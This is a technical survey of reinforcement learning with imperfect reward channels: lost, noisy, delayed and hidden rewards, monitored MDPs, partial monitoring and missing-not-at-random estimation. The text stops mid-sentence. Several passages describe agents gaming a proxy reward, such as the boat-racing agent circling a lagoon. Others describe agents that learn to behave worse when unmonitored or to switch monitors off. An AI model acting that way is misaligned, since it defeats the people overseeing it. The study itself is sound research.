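# Noisy, delayed, aggregated and selectively hidden rewards in reinforcement learning

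## The reward that counts and the signal the learner sees

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its environment changes, and the step is scored with a number called the reward. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) contrasts this with supervised learning, where the learner gets correct answers to copy. A reinforcement learner finds out how much an action earned, but not which action would have been best in the long run.

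In practice, the number an agent learns from can differ from the reward that determines whether its behaviour counts as good or bad. Textbook theory rules this out by assuming that each reward arrives immediately, is exact, and is attached to the action that earned it. An advertising system, for example, registers a click immediately but can conclude that a user did not click only after the user has left or enough time has passed (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021, *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*). *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot that spills water while its owner is out and receives no reprimand, though the spill is just as bad as if the owner had been home. Sensors also break, and human graders make mistakes or score only the finished job.

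### The standard problem

The usual model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition probability P(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule, possibly random, that picks an action in each state.

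The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of its rewards. Often a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose an episode (one run from start to finish) has three steps with rewards 2, 0 and −1. The undiscounted return (γ = 1) is 1. With γ = 0.9, the return is 2 + 0 − 0.81 = 1.19, because the final reward is multiplied by γ² = 0.81. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, interprets the discount as an assumption that the interaction ends at each step with probability 1 − γ.

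The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows that policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s first. An agent that knew the action values of the best policy could simply pick the highest one in every state. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates them from experience. After each step the agent adjusts one entry of a table:

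Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state, and α is a small step size. Suppose the current estimate is 0, the reward is 2, and the highest estimate at the next state is −1. With γ = 1 the target is 2 − 1 = 1, and a step size of 0.1 moves the estimate from 0 to 0.1.

Kaelbling and colleagues list what this kind of update needs to converge on the right values. The agent must keep trying every action in every state, the step size must shrink slowly, and the next states must follow the true transition probabilities. The reward r must have mean R(s, a) and bounded variance. Q-learning therefore needs rewards that are right on average, not exact ones, and whether an imperfection in the rewards is harmful depends largely on whether it changes that average.

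A bandit is a reinforcement learning problem with a single state. The name comes from slot machines. In each round the learner pulls one of K "arms", each with an unknown average reward. Bandits have no future states to plan for, so they are the standard setting for measuring how much reward is lost while learning. This loss is called regret, and it is the difference between what the best policy would have collected and what the learner collects. If the best arm's average reward is μ*, the regret after T rounds is Tμ* minus the expected sum of the averages of the arms the learner pulled. Each pull of an arm whose average is Δ below μ* adds Δ to the regret. Good algorithms keep the total near the sum of log(T)/Δ over the inferior arms, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

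### Two rewards and the channel between them

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) treats the true reward and the observed reward as two separate functions. The environment generates the true reward, and the agent is judged by it whether or not anyone sees it. The learner receives the observed reward instead. In one example, an agent in a boat-racing game circled a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and lost every race. It received a high observed reward despite a very low true reward. The paper therefore measures regret in true reward.

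The reward channel is the rule, possibly random, that turns true rewards into observed ones. Everitt and colleagues let it change a reward's size depending on the state. Parisi and colleagues also let it leave a reward unobserved, and in their monitored MDPs the agent's own actions can affect when that happens. Other channels delay rewards or add them together. None of these channels changes what the agent ought to do, because the true reward stays the same.

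The three-step episode from above, sent through five channels, looks like this. A dash means that nothing is due to arrive.

| Channel | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | After the episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 2 | 0 | −1 | – |
| Loss | 2 | 0 | blank | – |
| Noise | 2.3 | −0.4 | −0.8 | – |
| Delay of two steps, with labels | – | – | 2 (from step 1) | 0 (from step 2), −1 (from step 3) |
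| Aggregation | – | – | – | 1 |
| Anonymous arrival | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

When a reward is lost, the learner may mistake the blank for a zero. The episode then seems to have earned 2 instead of 1, and the harmful third action looks neutral. If the second reward had been lost instead, the same mistake would have done no damage, because the true reward there is 0.

Noise shifts each entry by a random amount. The shifts here are 0.3, −0.4 and 0.2, and the observed total is 1.1. If the shifts average zero over many episodes, Q-learning's condition on the reward still holds. Everitt and colleagues distinguish noisy reward channels, which most methods allow for, from corrupt ones, which are harder because the observed reward may be wrong even on average.

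The delayed rewards are all correct and carry their step numbers, so the learner can eventually fill in the whole row, but it has to act without them until they arrive. Aggregation leaves only the total, 1, which is the sum of (2, 0, −1) but also of (0, 0, 1), (−5, 3, 3) and countless other triples. The learner cannot tell from one episode which of them occurred.

With anonymous arrival, the learner receives at each step only the sum of the rewards that arrive then, with no label showing which actions earned them. In the table, the reward of 2 arrives two steps late and the others arrive immediately, so the learner receives 2 and −1 together at step 3 as a single reward of 1. A learner that credits each reward to the latest action will conclude that the first action earned nothing and the third earned 1, although the first was the only good action and the third the only bad one.

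### Random reward loss as the baseline

Random reward loss is the mildest of these imperfections. The learner sees each reward with a fixed probability p, which depends on nothing else, and otherwise gets a blank. It is a useful baseline because its effect on learning is easy to work out.

Suppose the agent takes the same action in the same state many times and averages only the rewards it sees. Let S be 1 when the agent sees the reward r and 0 when it does not, and let p be the probability that S is 1. The expected value of a reward, given that the agent saw it, is E[rS]/p. Since S is independent of r, this equals E[r]·p/p = E[r]. The average of the seen rewards is therefore an unbiased estimate of E[r], and the agent can compute it without knowing p.

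The agent has less data to learn from. One observation takes 1/p visits on average, so n observations take n/p. With p = 1/4, a hundred observations need about 400 visits, with a standard deviation of about 35. For a fixed number of visits, the typical error of the average grows by a factor of 1/√p, so it doubles at p = 1/4. Q-learning also still works if the agent updates only when a reward arrives, because the updates have the same distribution as before and there are only fewer of them.

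For bandits, Lancewicki and colleagues turn this into a regret bound. Their algorithm, successive elimination, pulls all remaining arms in turn and discards an arm once its plausible range of averages lies entirely below another arm's. Telling apart two arms with gap Δ takes on the order of log(T)/Δ² observations, which require 1/p times as many pulls, and each pull of the worse arm adds Δ to the regret. The regret is then of order log(T)/(pΔ), the ordinary bound divided by p. For T = 10,000 and Δ = 0.1, the ordinary expression is about 92, and at p = 1/4 it becomes about 368. These figures show only the scaling. They omit the proof's constants, which are large enough (40 in one version of the theorem, 325 in another) to make the guarantee useless at this T. The rate still improves on the earlier analysis that Lancewicki and colleagues compare with theirs, which added the number of missing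 rewards, (1 − p)T, to the regret bound. A bound that grows in proportion to T doesn't rule out that the algorithm never learns anything.

This result requires the learner to tell a blank from a zero. If it records blanks as zeros, an arm with mean μ whose rewards get through with probability p appears to have mean pμ. The ranking of the arms stays the same if p is equal for all of them, but it can change if p differs. For example, an arm with mean 0.6 whose rewards get through half the time would appear to have mean 0.3 and lose to a fully visible arm with mean 0.4. Skipping the blanks avoids this error even when p differs between arms.

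The other condition is that whether a reward is lost does not depend on its size. When this condition fails, the problem is harder to correct. Lancewicki and colleagues point out that if low rewards are more likely to be observed than high ones, the average of the observed rewards is biased downward. The bias can run in opposite directions for different arms, which can make the best arm look worse than another.

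### Sparse rewards, hidden states and late consequences

Three familiar difficulties of reinforcement learning resemble imperfect channels and are something else.

Sparse rewards are nearly always zero, as when an agent gets a single point for reaching the exit of a maze. The learner sees every reward, and the zeros are true. Exploration is hard because the agent may wander for a long time before it finds anything informative. Parisi and colleagues note that the usual remedy, bonus rewards for visiting unfamiliar states, may help an agent explore when rewards are hidden but cannot replace those rewards. The learner may not be able to tell from the numbers alone whether its rewards are sparse or hidden, and needs an assumption about the channel to distinguish the two. The anonymous row in the table, for example, reads 0, 0, 1, which a sparse environment with a reward at the end would also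 produce.

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent doesn't see the state itself, only an observation that gives partial information about it. In Murphy's example of a maze, the same view of a door could belong to many locations. An ideal agent would keep a probability for every possible state and update it after each observation, but this is intractable in general. The agent normally still sees its rewards, however. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) includes them, by definition, in the history on which the agent bases its choices.

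A reward channel affects the rewards the learner sees but leaves the states visible. Once learning is over, the channel no longer matters, because a finished policy needs the current state to run but not the rewards. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability*, study a channel that randomly loses the state and the reward together. The agent must then act on the last state it saw and the actions it has taken since, and even the best policy under this restriction can collect less reward than one that always sees the state. They prove that learning is still efficient, with regret growing as the square root of the number of episodes, but they measure that regret against the best policy available with the same missing observations.

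"Delayed reward" has two meanings. Kaelbling and colleagues use the older one, in which an action may pay off only many steps later. A chess move, for example, can lose the game thirty moves before the end. The agent sees every reward as soon as the environment generates it, but has to work out which earlier action was responsible. This is the problem of temporal credit assignment. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate it with a small MDP in which the agent chooses at every step, but only the first choice affects whether it reaches the reward. Q-learning handles such cases by passing value backwards. The state just before the reward gains value first, then the state before that, until the value reaches the decisive choice.

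In the newer meaning, the reward for a step exists at that step but reaches the learner later. Liotet (2023), in *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, calls this a reward collection delay, and the waiting time is also called "feedback delay". He argues that as long as the late rewards carry labels, the delay usually affects how fast the agent learns, not how well it performs in the end.

Liotet also concedes that the distinction between the meanings can be unclear. One can treat the result of a chess game as the only reward, or as the sum of unseen rewards for the separate moves, all delivered at the end. Methods that split a total back into per-step rewards rely on the second description. Which description fits depends on how the designer defined the true reward.

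### Identifiability and cost

Two questions apply to every reward channel. The first is whether policy values are identifiable, meaning that unlimited observations would determine them. The second is how much the channel's imperfection increases the number of samples needed or the regret incurred.

Some reward channels make it impossible to work out the true reward from the signal the learner sees. Everitt and colleagues show this by constructing pairs of environments that no learner can tell apart. In a simple version, state A is worth 1 and state B is worth 0 in one world, and the channel reports these rewards accurately. In the other world, A is worth 0 and B is worth 1, but the channel reports the opposite, so the learner sees 1 in A and 0 in B in both worlds. Over t steps, any policy's true returns in the two worlds add up to t, so a policy that does better in one does worse in the other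 by the same amount. More data cannot help, so the learner needs either an assumption that rules out one of the worlds or a second source of information.

A learner can identify policy values without recovering every reward. Under aggregation it never sees per-step rewards, but if it runs a policy many times, the average of the totals converges to the policy's value. A channel that adds 0.5 to every reward makes each reward wrong but preserves the ranking of policies as long as all episodes have the same length. If lengths vary, the ranking can reverse. For example, a three-step episode with a true return of 1 has an observed return of 2.5, while a five-step episode with a true return of 0.5 has an observed return of 3.

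The second question matters because a positive answer to the first guarantees only that learning succeeds eventually. Kaelbling and colleagues call such guarantees "reassuring, but useless in practical terms". Sample counts measure how much experience the agent needs to find a good policy, and regret also accounts for the mistakes it makes along the way. If rewards are hidden at random and the agent sees each one with probability p = 0.001, it can still identify every policy's value but needs a thousand times as many visits.

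## Rewards hidden depending on the agent's actions or on their own value

When rewards go missing at random, the rewards an agent sees are a representative sample of those it earned. The sample can be biased if the agent's actions affect which rewards it sees. For example, a household robot gets no feedback in rooms without sensors, and it chooses which rooms to enter. The sample can also be biased if the chance of seeing a reward depends on its size, as when an advertiser loses track of large purchases more often than small ones.

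### Partial monitoring

Partial monitoring is the bandit version of the problem. In each round the learner picks an action and the environment picks an outcome. A loss matrix gives the loss for each pair of action and outcome, and a signal matrix gives the symbol the learner sees. The learner knows both matrices but sees only the symbol, not the outcome or the loss. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight.

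For example, a grocer receives crates of fruit and can ship, scrap or open each one. Shipping a bad crate or scrapping a good one costs 1, and opening a crate costs c whether the fruit is good or bad.

| Action | Loss if good | Loss if bad | Signal if good | Signal if bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 0 | 1 | blank | blank |
| Scrap | 1 | 0 | blank | blank |
| Open | c | c | "good" | "bad" |

Bartók, Foster and colleagues proved in *Partial Monitoring—Classification, Regret Bounds, and Algorithms* (2014) that every game with finitely many actions and outcomes belongs to one of four classes, according to the best regret a learner can guarantee over T rounds: 0 or, up to logarithmic factors, order √T, T^(2/3) or T. Small changes to the crate game produce examples of all four classes.

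If opening is free (c = 0), the grocer opens every crate and has no regret. Now let c = 0.3 and let q be the share of bad crates. Shipping costs q per crate on average and scrapping costs 1 − q, so opening is best when q is between 0.3 and 0.7. The grocer can keep opening crates while in doubt. When q is close to 0.3 and the choice between shipping and opening is hard, opening costs only slightly more than shipping. The regret is of order √T, as in an ordinary bandit.

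With c = 0.6, opening is never the best action, because the better of shipping and scrapping costs at most 0.5 on average. But only opening a crate gives the grocer information, and each look costs at least 0.1 more than the best action. After n looks, the error in the estimate of q is about 1/√n. A grocer who then commits to shipping or scrapping can lose about that much per round if q is near 0.5. The total regret over T rounds is of order n + T/√n, which is smallest when n is about T^(2/3). For a million crates, that is about 10,000 looks and a regret of the same order, compared with about 1,000 for a √T game. If the grocer cannot open crates, the signals contain no information and the regret grows in proportion to T.

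In general, a game's class depends on how the learner can estimate the difference in loss between two actions that compete to be the best. In √T games, the learner can estimate it from the signals of those actions, or of others that tie with them where the best action changes. In T^(2/3) games, the learner has to take a worse action to estimate it. In games of order T, no combination of signals is enough to estimate it.

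### Paying to see a reward

Active reinforcement learning extends this kind of observation to problems with changing states. The agent decides with each ordinary action whether to accept a fixed penalty to observe the reward. It earns the reward even if it doesn't observe it.

Suppose the agent knows that arm A always gives a reward of 0.5. Arm B gives either 0 every time or 1 every time, with equal probability, and observing its reward subtracts 2 from the agent's total. Pulling B once gives 0.5 on average, the same as pulling A, so the only expected loss from trying B is the 2 for observing it. Half the time, the agent discovers that B gives 1 and gains an extra 0.5 in each remaining round. Over T rounds the expected gain is 0.25(T − 1), which exceeds 2 when T is greater than 9. Observing the reward helps only by improving later decisions, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how many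 rounds remain.

### Monitored Markov decision processes

Parisi and colleagues point out that active reinforcement learning assumes a yes-or-no request, a constant fee and a perfect answer. In a monitored MDP, seeing a reward may instead require several steps, such as walking to a sensor and switching it on, and a request can fail. The formal definition is the tuple ⟨Sᵉ, Aᵉ, Pᵉ, Rᵉ, M, Sᵐ, Aᵐ, Pᵐ, Rᵐ, γ⟩. The letters marked e describe the environment, an ordinary MDP. Those marked m describe the monitor, a second process with its own states, actions, transitions and rewards. Each step runs as follows:

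1. The agent sees the environment state sᵉ and the monitor state sᵐ, and picks an environment action aᵉ and a monitor action aᵐ.
2. The environment generates the true reward rᵉ. The monitor generates a reward rᵐ, often a fee such as −0.2, which the agent always sees.
3. The monitor function M takes rᵉ, sᵐ and aᵐ and returns the observed reward r̂ᵉ, which the paper calls the proxy reward. It is either a number or the symbol ⊥, which means "unobservable".
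4. Both states change. The next monitor state can depend on both current states and both actions.

The agent's goal is to maximise the discounted sum of rᵉ + rᵐ, including every rᵉ that it did not see. Keeping the two processes separate makes it explicit that monitoring does not change the environment's rewards. Without this separation, the agent could treat spilling water while the owner is out as a different, harmless action. Treating the owner's reprimand as a late reward wouldn't solve this, because the water may dry before the owner gets home.

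An example with three states in a row, A, B and C, shows why the agent cannot treat ⊥ as a number. Moving between A and B earns −10 in one direction and +2 in the other, and moving between B and C earns −1 in one direction and +1 in the other. The agent can request monitoring on any move without losing reward, and otherwise it sees ⊥. A round trip between A and B earns −8 and one between B and C earns 0, so a far-sighted agent should stay between B and C.

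If the agent reads ⊥ as 0, it learns that the −10 move earns −10 with monitoring and 0 without. It therefore makes that move without monitoring but requests monitoring for the +2 move, because 2 is better than 0. The round trip between A and B now appears to earn 2. By the same error, the trip between B and C appears to earn 1, so the agent settles into the loop between A and B, which actually loses 8 each time. A monitor can also mislead the agent without hiding any rewards. If M clips every reward to the range from −1 to 1, as is common in reinforcement learning, both loops appear to earn 0.

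### Five ways to handle a missing reward

Parisi and colleagues tested five variants of Q-learning on 3×3 grids. The agent starts in the top-left cell and has 50 steps to reach the goal, which gives a reward of 1. In the Simple grid, the agent can ask to see the current reward, but each request gives it −0.2. The Penalty grid adds cells that give −10. In the Button grid, the agent instead moves down in one particular cell to switch a monitor that reveals rewards on or off. The monitor starts on or off at random and gives −0.2 per step while it is on. The optimal policy is to reach the goal without touching a penalty cell or asking to see rewards. In the Button grid, the agent should leave the monitor off, or switch it off on the way to the goal if it started on.

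| Treatment of ⊥ | Simple | Penalty | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace it with 0 | Pays to see the goal reward | Ignores penalty cells | Presses the button and ignores penalty cells |
| Skip the update | Pays at every step | Pays at every step | Leaves the monitor on; moves at random when it is off |
| Two value tables, added together | Optimal | Optimal | Walks into a wall in the starting corner when the monitor is on |
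| Two value tables, environment first | Optimal | Optimal | Leaves the monitor on |
| Learned reward model | Optimal | Optimal | Optimal |

Each variant settled on the same policy in all 100 runs within 10,000 steps. Skipping the update works when rewards are lost at random, but here the entries for unmonitored actions are never updated, so they keep their initial values.

The next two variants keep one table of values for environment rewards, updated only when the agent observes the reward, and another for monitor rewards. The first variant adds the two tables, which fails in the starting corner of the Button grid. The best action there is to go down along the safe path according to the environment table, but to go right over a penalty cell according to the monitor table, because that ends the episode soonest and so stops the negative monitor rewards. Neither action has the highest summed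 value, and the agent walks into a wall. This happens because the values in each table are calculated as if the agent will go on to take that table's best actions, and no single policy can do that for both. The second variant chooses the environment action first, which removes the conflict, but the agent then never switches the monitor off because pressing the button earns no environment reward.

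The last variant learns a reward model R̂(sᵉ, aᵉ), which is the running average of the rewards the agent has seen for each environment state and action. It uses this average in every update, whether or not it saw the current reward:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ R̂(sᵉ, aᵉ) + rᵐ + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here the state s and action a each combine an environment part and a monitor part. The model does not depend on the monitor state, so once the agent has seen a reward of −10 for entering a cell, it assigns −10 to the same move when nobody is watching.

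Parisi and colleagues prove that this variant converges to an optimal policy in any finite monitored MDP that meets three conditions:

- **Ergodic process:** with endless exploration, the agent can reach every combination of environment and monitor states from every other.
- **Ergodic monitor:** with endless exploration, the agent sees rewards for every environment state and action.
- **Truthful monitor:** the observed reward is always either the true reward or ⊥.

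Under the first two conditions, the agent observes the reward for each environment state and action infinitely often, and the third ensures that every observed reward is the true one. The running averages then converge to the mean true rewards, and the update becomes ordinary Q-learning with correct rewards.

When rewards are random, the proof's step about averages requires more than truthfulness, because the definition lets M hide rewards based on their size. Suppose a move earns 0 or 10 with equal probability and M hides four fifths of the 10s. The agent sees only true rewards, and sees both values infinitely often, but the average of the rewards it sees converges to 1.67 instead of 5. The proof is sound if each state and action has a fixed reward, or if hiding does not depend on the reward's size.

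Learning the model also takes time. A version of Q-learning that always received the true reward converged up to twice as fast on grids with noisy rewards.

### Exploration without optimism

The convergence proof assumes that the agent keeps exploring. Many efficient exploration methods rely on optimism, which means the agent starts with high estimates for actions it has not tried and takes the action with the highest estimate. If the reward is lower than expected, the agent reduces its estimate and tries something else, but it can't make this correction if it doesn't see the reward.

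*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates the failure with a corridor that has a small coin at the left end and a large coin at the right. The agent starts next to the small coin and sees coin rewards only after pushing a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent has equally high estimates for both coins, so it takes the nearer one and skips the button to avoid the penalty. Because it sees no reward, its estimate stays high and it goes left every time. To learn what the coins are worth, the agent has to take an action it knows to be inferior, as in the crate game with c = 0.6. The paper cites similar arguments against optimism from earlier work on active reinforcement learning and partial monitoring.

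Its alternative separates exploration from reward estimates. At each step t, the agent finds the state-action pair it has visited least often and computes log(t)/N, where N is the number of visits to that pair. If this ratio exceeds a threshold β̄, the agent moves toward that pair. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest Q-value. To reach these pairs, the agent uses Q-learning to learn a separate table for each target pair, with a reward of 1 for visiting the target and 0 otherwise. The agent computes this reward itself, so the monitor cannot hide it.

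If the agent can reach any target within D̄ steps on average, it spends an expected fraction of less than K·D̄·(log(t)/β̄ + 1)/t of its first t steps exploring, where K is the number of pairs. This fraction shrinks to zero as t grows, although the agent never stops exploring. With 40 pairs, D̄ = 10 and β̄ = 1, the bound is 41% after 10,000 steps and 0.6% after a million.

The experiments used several small environments, five kinds of monitor and 100 runs per setting. With one monitor the agent could ask to see a reward, and with another it had to perform a correct sequence of penalized actions before seeing any. Only the new method found the optimal policy in the vast majority of runs in every setting. Pure optimism was best when the environment was deterministic and every reward was visible, but it often failed even when the monitor randomly hid non-zero rewards only half the time. An agent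 that uses a poor early model to estimate hidden rewards can stop exploring before it has collected enough rewards to correct the model.

### Rewards that never become visible

Suppose the agent can go left, up or right. Up leads to gold and right to a snake. Left leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent never sees which, however much it explores. The ergodic monitor condition therefore fails, and no algorithm can guarantee finding the optimal policy.

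Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, aim instead for a minimax-optimal policy, which is the best policy for the worst case among the monitored MDPs that the agent can't tell apart. In that worst case, every permanently hidden reward has its lowest possible value. In the example, this policy goes up, even if the treasure is on the left. If every reward is visible somewhere, there is only one candidate MDP, so the minimax-optimal policy is optimal.

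The agent does not know in advance which rewards are permanently hidden. An optimistic agent would keep looking for them forever, while one that assumed the worst about every unseen reward might never look for those it could see. The algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, alternates between two kinds of episode. In "optimise" episodes, it assigns the lowest possible value to every reward it has never seen and adds bonuses for its uncertainty about everything else. In "observe" episodes, it seeks unseen rewards. After n failed attempts to see one, it treats the chance of seeing it as at most 1 − exp(−β/n), where β sets how conservative the bound is. With β = 3, this limit is 63% after 3 attempts, 10% after 30 and 1% after 300, so the agent gradually stops looking.

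With high probability, the policy is within ε of the minimax-optimal value at all but a number of steps of order

|S| |A| H / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here |S| and |A| count the joint states and actions, H is the maximum episode length, and ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward. The factor 1/ρ matches the cost of random reward loss, and Kazemipour and colleagues show with a lower bound for bandits that it is essentially unavoidable. The bound is far too large to predict actual training times. With γ = 0.99, the discount term alone contributes a factor of 10¹⁰. In practice they tuned the bonuses by hand and let the number of observe episodes grow as the logarithm of the total.

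Kazemipour and colleagues tested the algorithm in a grid where some cells always give a reward of −10 that the agent never sees. The agent has to switch on a monitor to see the other rewards. The algorithm learned to avoid those cells and reach the treasure, even when the monitor revealed a reward only 5% of the time. Learning was much slower in that case, but giving the agent a correct model of the monitor reduced the number of steps by about 30%. The exploration method from 2024 kept entering the cells with hidden rewards because it never corrected its random initial guesses about them. Kazemipour and colleagues note that this older method would also converge if it started with pessimistic guesses. Across 48 benchmarks from the earlier paper, the new algorithm did better than the older method in 43 and about equally well in 5.

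### Generalising to rewards nobody has shown

These methods store a table with a separate entry for each state, which rules out large problems. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) replaces the tables with neural networks. A robot waters eight plants on a 10×10 grid with more than 10²¹ possible states. It receives 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor. When the robot could see a reward by taking a penalty of 0.2, the version with a learned reward model came close to the optimal return and soon stopped taking the penalty. Treating ⊥ as 0 again produced an agent that kept taking it.

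In the next experiment, the robot saw rewards only in the left half of the room. A table-based learner could never know whether to water plants on the right. The network watered them correctly because plants look the same on both sides. The reward model's mean squared error on hidden rewards was 1.004 times its error on visible ones, so it was almost equally accurate in both halves. The problem is still unsolvable by the formal definition. The network's success depended on the assumption that similar-looking states have similar rewards, which was true here.

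It was false when the researchers added cacti to the hidden half. Watering a cactus gives a reward of −1, but the robot never observed this penalty and watered cacti about as often as plants. The error ratio rose above 2 × 10⁹. Predicting +1 when the reward is −1 gives a squared error of only 4, so the ratio is this large mainly because the error on the visible rewards is near zero. The failure is still clear from the watering counts.

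As a remedy, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models with different random starting weights. The models' predictions tend to be similar for familiar plants and to differ for unfamiliar ones. At each iteration, their method draws N models and improves the policy against the average of the k models that give it the lowest value. In a test with new kinds of plant in the hidden half, a policy trained on an ordinary reward model watered one kind 4.01 times per episode on average. The cautious policies, with N = 10 and k = 5 or k = 1, watered it about a fifth as often, and they watered familiar plants more often than the ordinary policy did. The evidence for caution rests mostly on this one kind of plant, because the ordinary policy rarely or never watered the other four. The ordinary policy's average for that kind also varied widely between runs (the 95% interval is 0.81 to 8.02).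 Caution has the same drawback as minimax behaviour, in that the unfamiliar plants would have gone without water even if they had needed it.

### Rewards missing not at random

Statisticians call a reward "missing not at random" when its chance of being visible depends on its own value, even after accounting for the state and action. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) gives the example of patients who skip a questionnaire because their symptoms have worsened. In online marketing, a customer may click an advertisement on a phone and make a large purchase on a computer. The advertiser easily records when a customer buys nothing, but loses the link between this click and the purchase.

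Suppose 10% of customers shown advertisement A spend 100 and the rest spend nothing, for a true average of 10. Of those shown advertisement B, 30% spend 20 and the rest spend nothing, for an average of 6. The advertiser sees every zero and every purchase of 20, but only a quarter of the purchases of 100. The average of the visible results for A is therefore (0.025 × 100)/(0.9 + 0.025) = 2.70, while B still averages 6 and looks better. Ignoring the missing rewards causes this error, and filling them in with the average of the visible rewards leaves the estimate unchanged. With more customers, the estimate for A converges to 2.70 instead of 10.

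If the advertiser knew the visibility rate for each purchase size, it could count each visible purchase of 100 four times and recover the average of 10. This method is called inverse propensity weighting. The rates are hard to estimate because the advertiser does not know how large the missing purchases were.

Wei and colleagues use the next state as a source of information about the missing reward, which they call a shadow variable. Their method is for off-policy evaluation, which means estimating what one policy would earn from data collected under another. It looks for a "bridge" function b(s, a, s′) of the state, action and next state whose average equals the reward, for every possible reward value:

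E[b(s, a, s′) | r, s, a] = r

In the advertising example, suppose 20% of customers who buy nothing from A return to the site within a week, compared with 70% of those who spend 100. If the bridge b is x for customers who return and y for those who don't, it must satisfy 0.2x + 0.8y = 0 and 0.7x + 0.3y = 100, so x = 160 and y = −40. Neither value is a possible purchase, but a quarter of A's customers return (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7), so the average of b is 0.25 × 160 − 0.75 × 40 = 10, the true mean. The estimator keeps the visible rewards and uses b only for the missing ones, which gives the same average here. It then works backwards through the episode to find the value of the policy.

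The method depends on several assumptions:

- **Exclusion:** once the state, action and reward are fixed, the next state has no further connection with whether the reward was visible. The return rates among visible purchases then also apply to hidden ones, so the advertiser can fit the bridge to the visible data.
- **Relevance and completeness:** the next state must carry enough information to distinguish the possible rewards. With finitely many values, there must be at least as many next states as rewards.
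- **Positivity:** every reward value must sometimes be visible and sometimes missing. The calculation above needs only the first half of this, since the advertiser sees all the zeros.

Exclusion would fail if an unrecorded illness both made a patient skip the questionnaire and worsened the next measurements. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that such hidden causes can bias the estimate. Weak relevance makes the estimate unstable. If the return rates were 20% and 21%, the bridge values would be 8,000 and −2,000, and a small error in the rates would change the estimate greatly. The error bound therefore includes a factor for how poorly the next state identifies the reward, and it grows with the square of the episode length.

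In simulations with eight-step episodes, up to 2,048 trajectories and about 20%, 40% or 80% of rewards missing, the method had lower error than four alternatives, including ignoring the missing rewards, filling them in by regression and a version of inverse propensity weighting. The second test used hospital records of 13,943 patients with sepsis, from which the researchers removed rewards. The method had the smallest bias, but this test was probably easy. The reward was the fall in an organ failure score from one step to the next, and the patient's state included that score, so the next state would almost completely determine the missing reward.

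Takehi, Asami and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward*, aim to learn a policy from logged bandit data in which the target reward, such as a purchase or a rating, is often missing. To help, they use secondary rewards, such as clicks and viewing time, which are always visible. Optimising clicks alone could produce a policy that attracts clicks but few purchases, while using only the visible purchases wastes most of the data.

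Their method, HyPeR, first predicts the target reward from the context and action, then revises the prediction once the secondary rewards are known. If the target reward is visible, the method adds the remaining error divided by the probability of seeing the reward. Suppose the first prediction is 4, the revised prediction is 6, the true reward is 7 and the probability of seeing it is 1/4. The estimate is 6 + 4 × (7 − 6) = 10 when the reward is visible and 6 when it is not, which averages to 7. Without the secondary rewards, the estimate would be 4 + 4 × (7 − 4) = 16 when the reward is visible and 4 when it is not, which also averages to 7 but has a standard deviation of 5.2 instead of 1.7. Takehi and colleagues prove that the full estimator, which also corrects for the difference between the old and new policies, is unbiased. Its variance is lower whenever the secondary rewards improve the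 prediction. They also find that giving secondary rewards more weight than the stated goal calls for can improve the learned policy, because the lower variance can outweigh the added bias.

HyPeR assumes that the chance of seeing the target reward depends only on the context, not on the action or the reward itself. It reduces the noise from missing rewards but does not correct the selection bias in the advertising example. A single visibility rate would still give each visible purchase of 100 far too little weight, and predictions fitted to the visible purchases would also be too low.

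## Random errors with known or estimated rates

A reward that arrives on time can still contain random errors, caused for example by sensor noise or careless grading. Errors that average to zero only slow learning, but errors with a nonzero average can change which policy looks best, and the learner may have to correct for them.

### Noise that averages to zero

Suppose the learner observes r̃ = r + ε, where the noise ε has mean zero for every state-action pair. The observed rewards are then correct on average, as Q-learning requires. Every policy keeps the same expected return, so the best policy doesn't change. This holds for episodes of any length, because the noise from each extra step also averages zero.

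The noise increases the number of samples the learner needs. If the true reward varies with standard deviation σ and the noise independently adds standard deviation τ, the average of n observations has variance (σ² + τ²)/n, so the learner needs 1 + τ²/σ² times as many observations for the same accuracy. With σ = 1 and τ = 3, that is ten times as many.

With a fixed step size, the noise in a value estimate never averages out completely. In a bandit with α = 0.1, the estimate's variance settles at α/(2 − α), or 1/19, of the variance of a single observed reward, however long the learner continues. A smaller step size reduces this but slows learning. Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed learning the reward separately. Their method fits an estimate R̂ to the observed rewards and uses it in every value update,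 like the reward model in monitored MDPs, but in order to reduce variance. If R̂ is the average of N observations and the noise is unrelated to the next state, the variance of the update's target falls from

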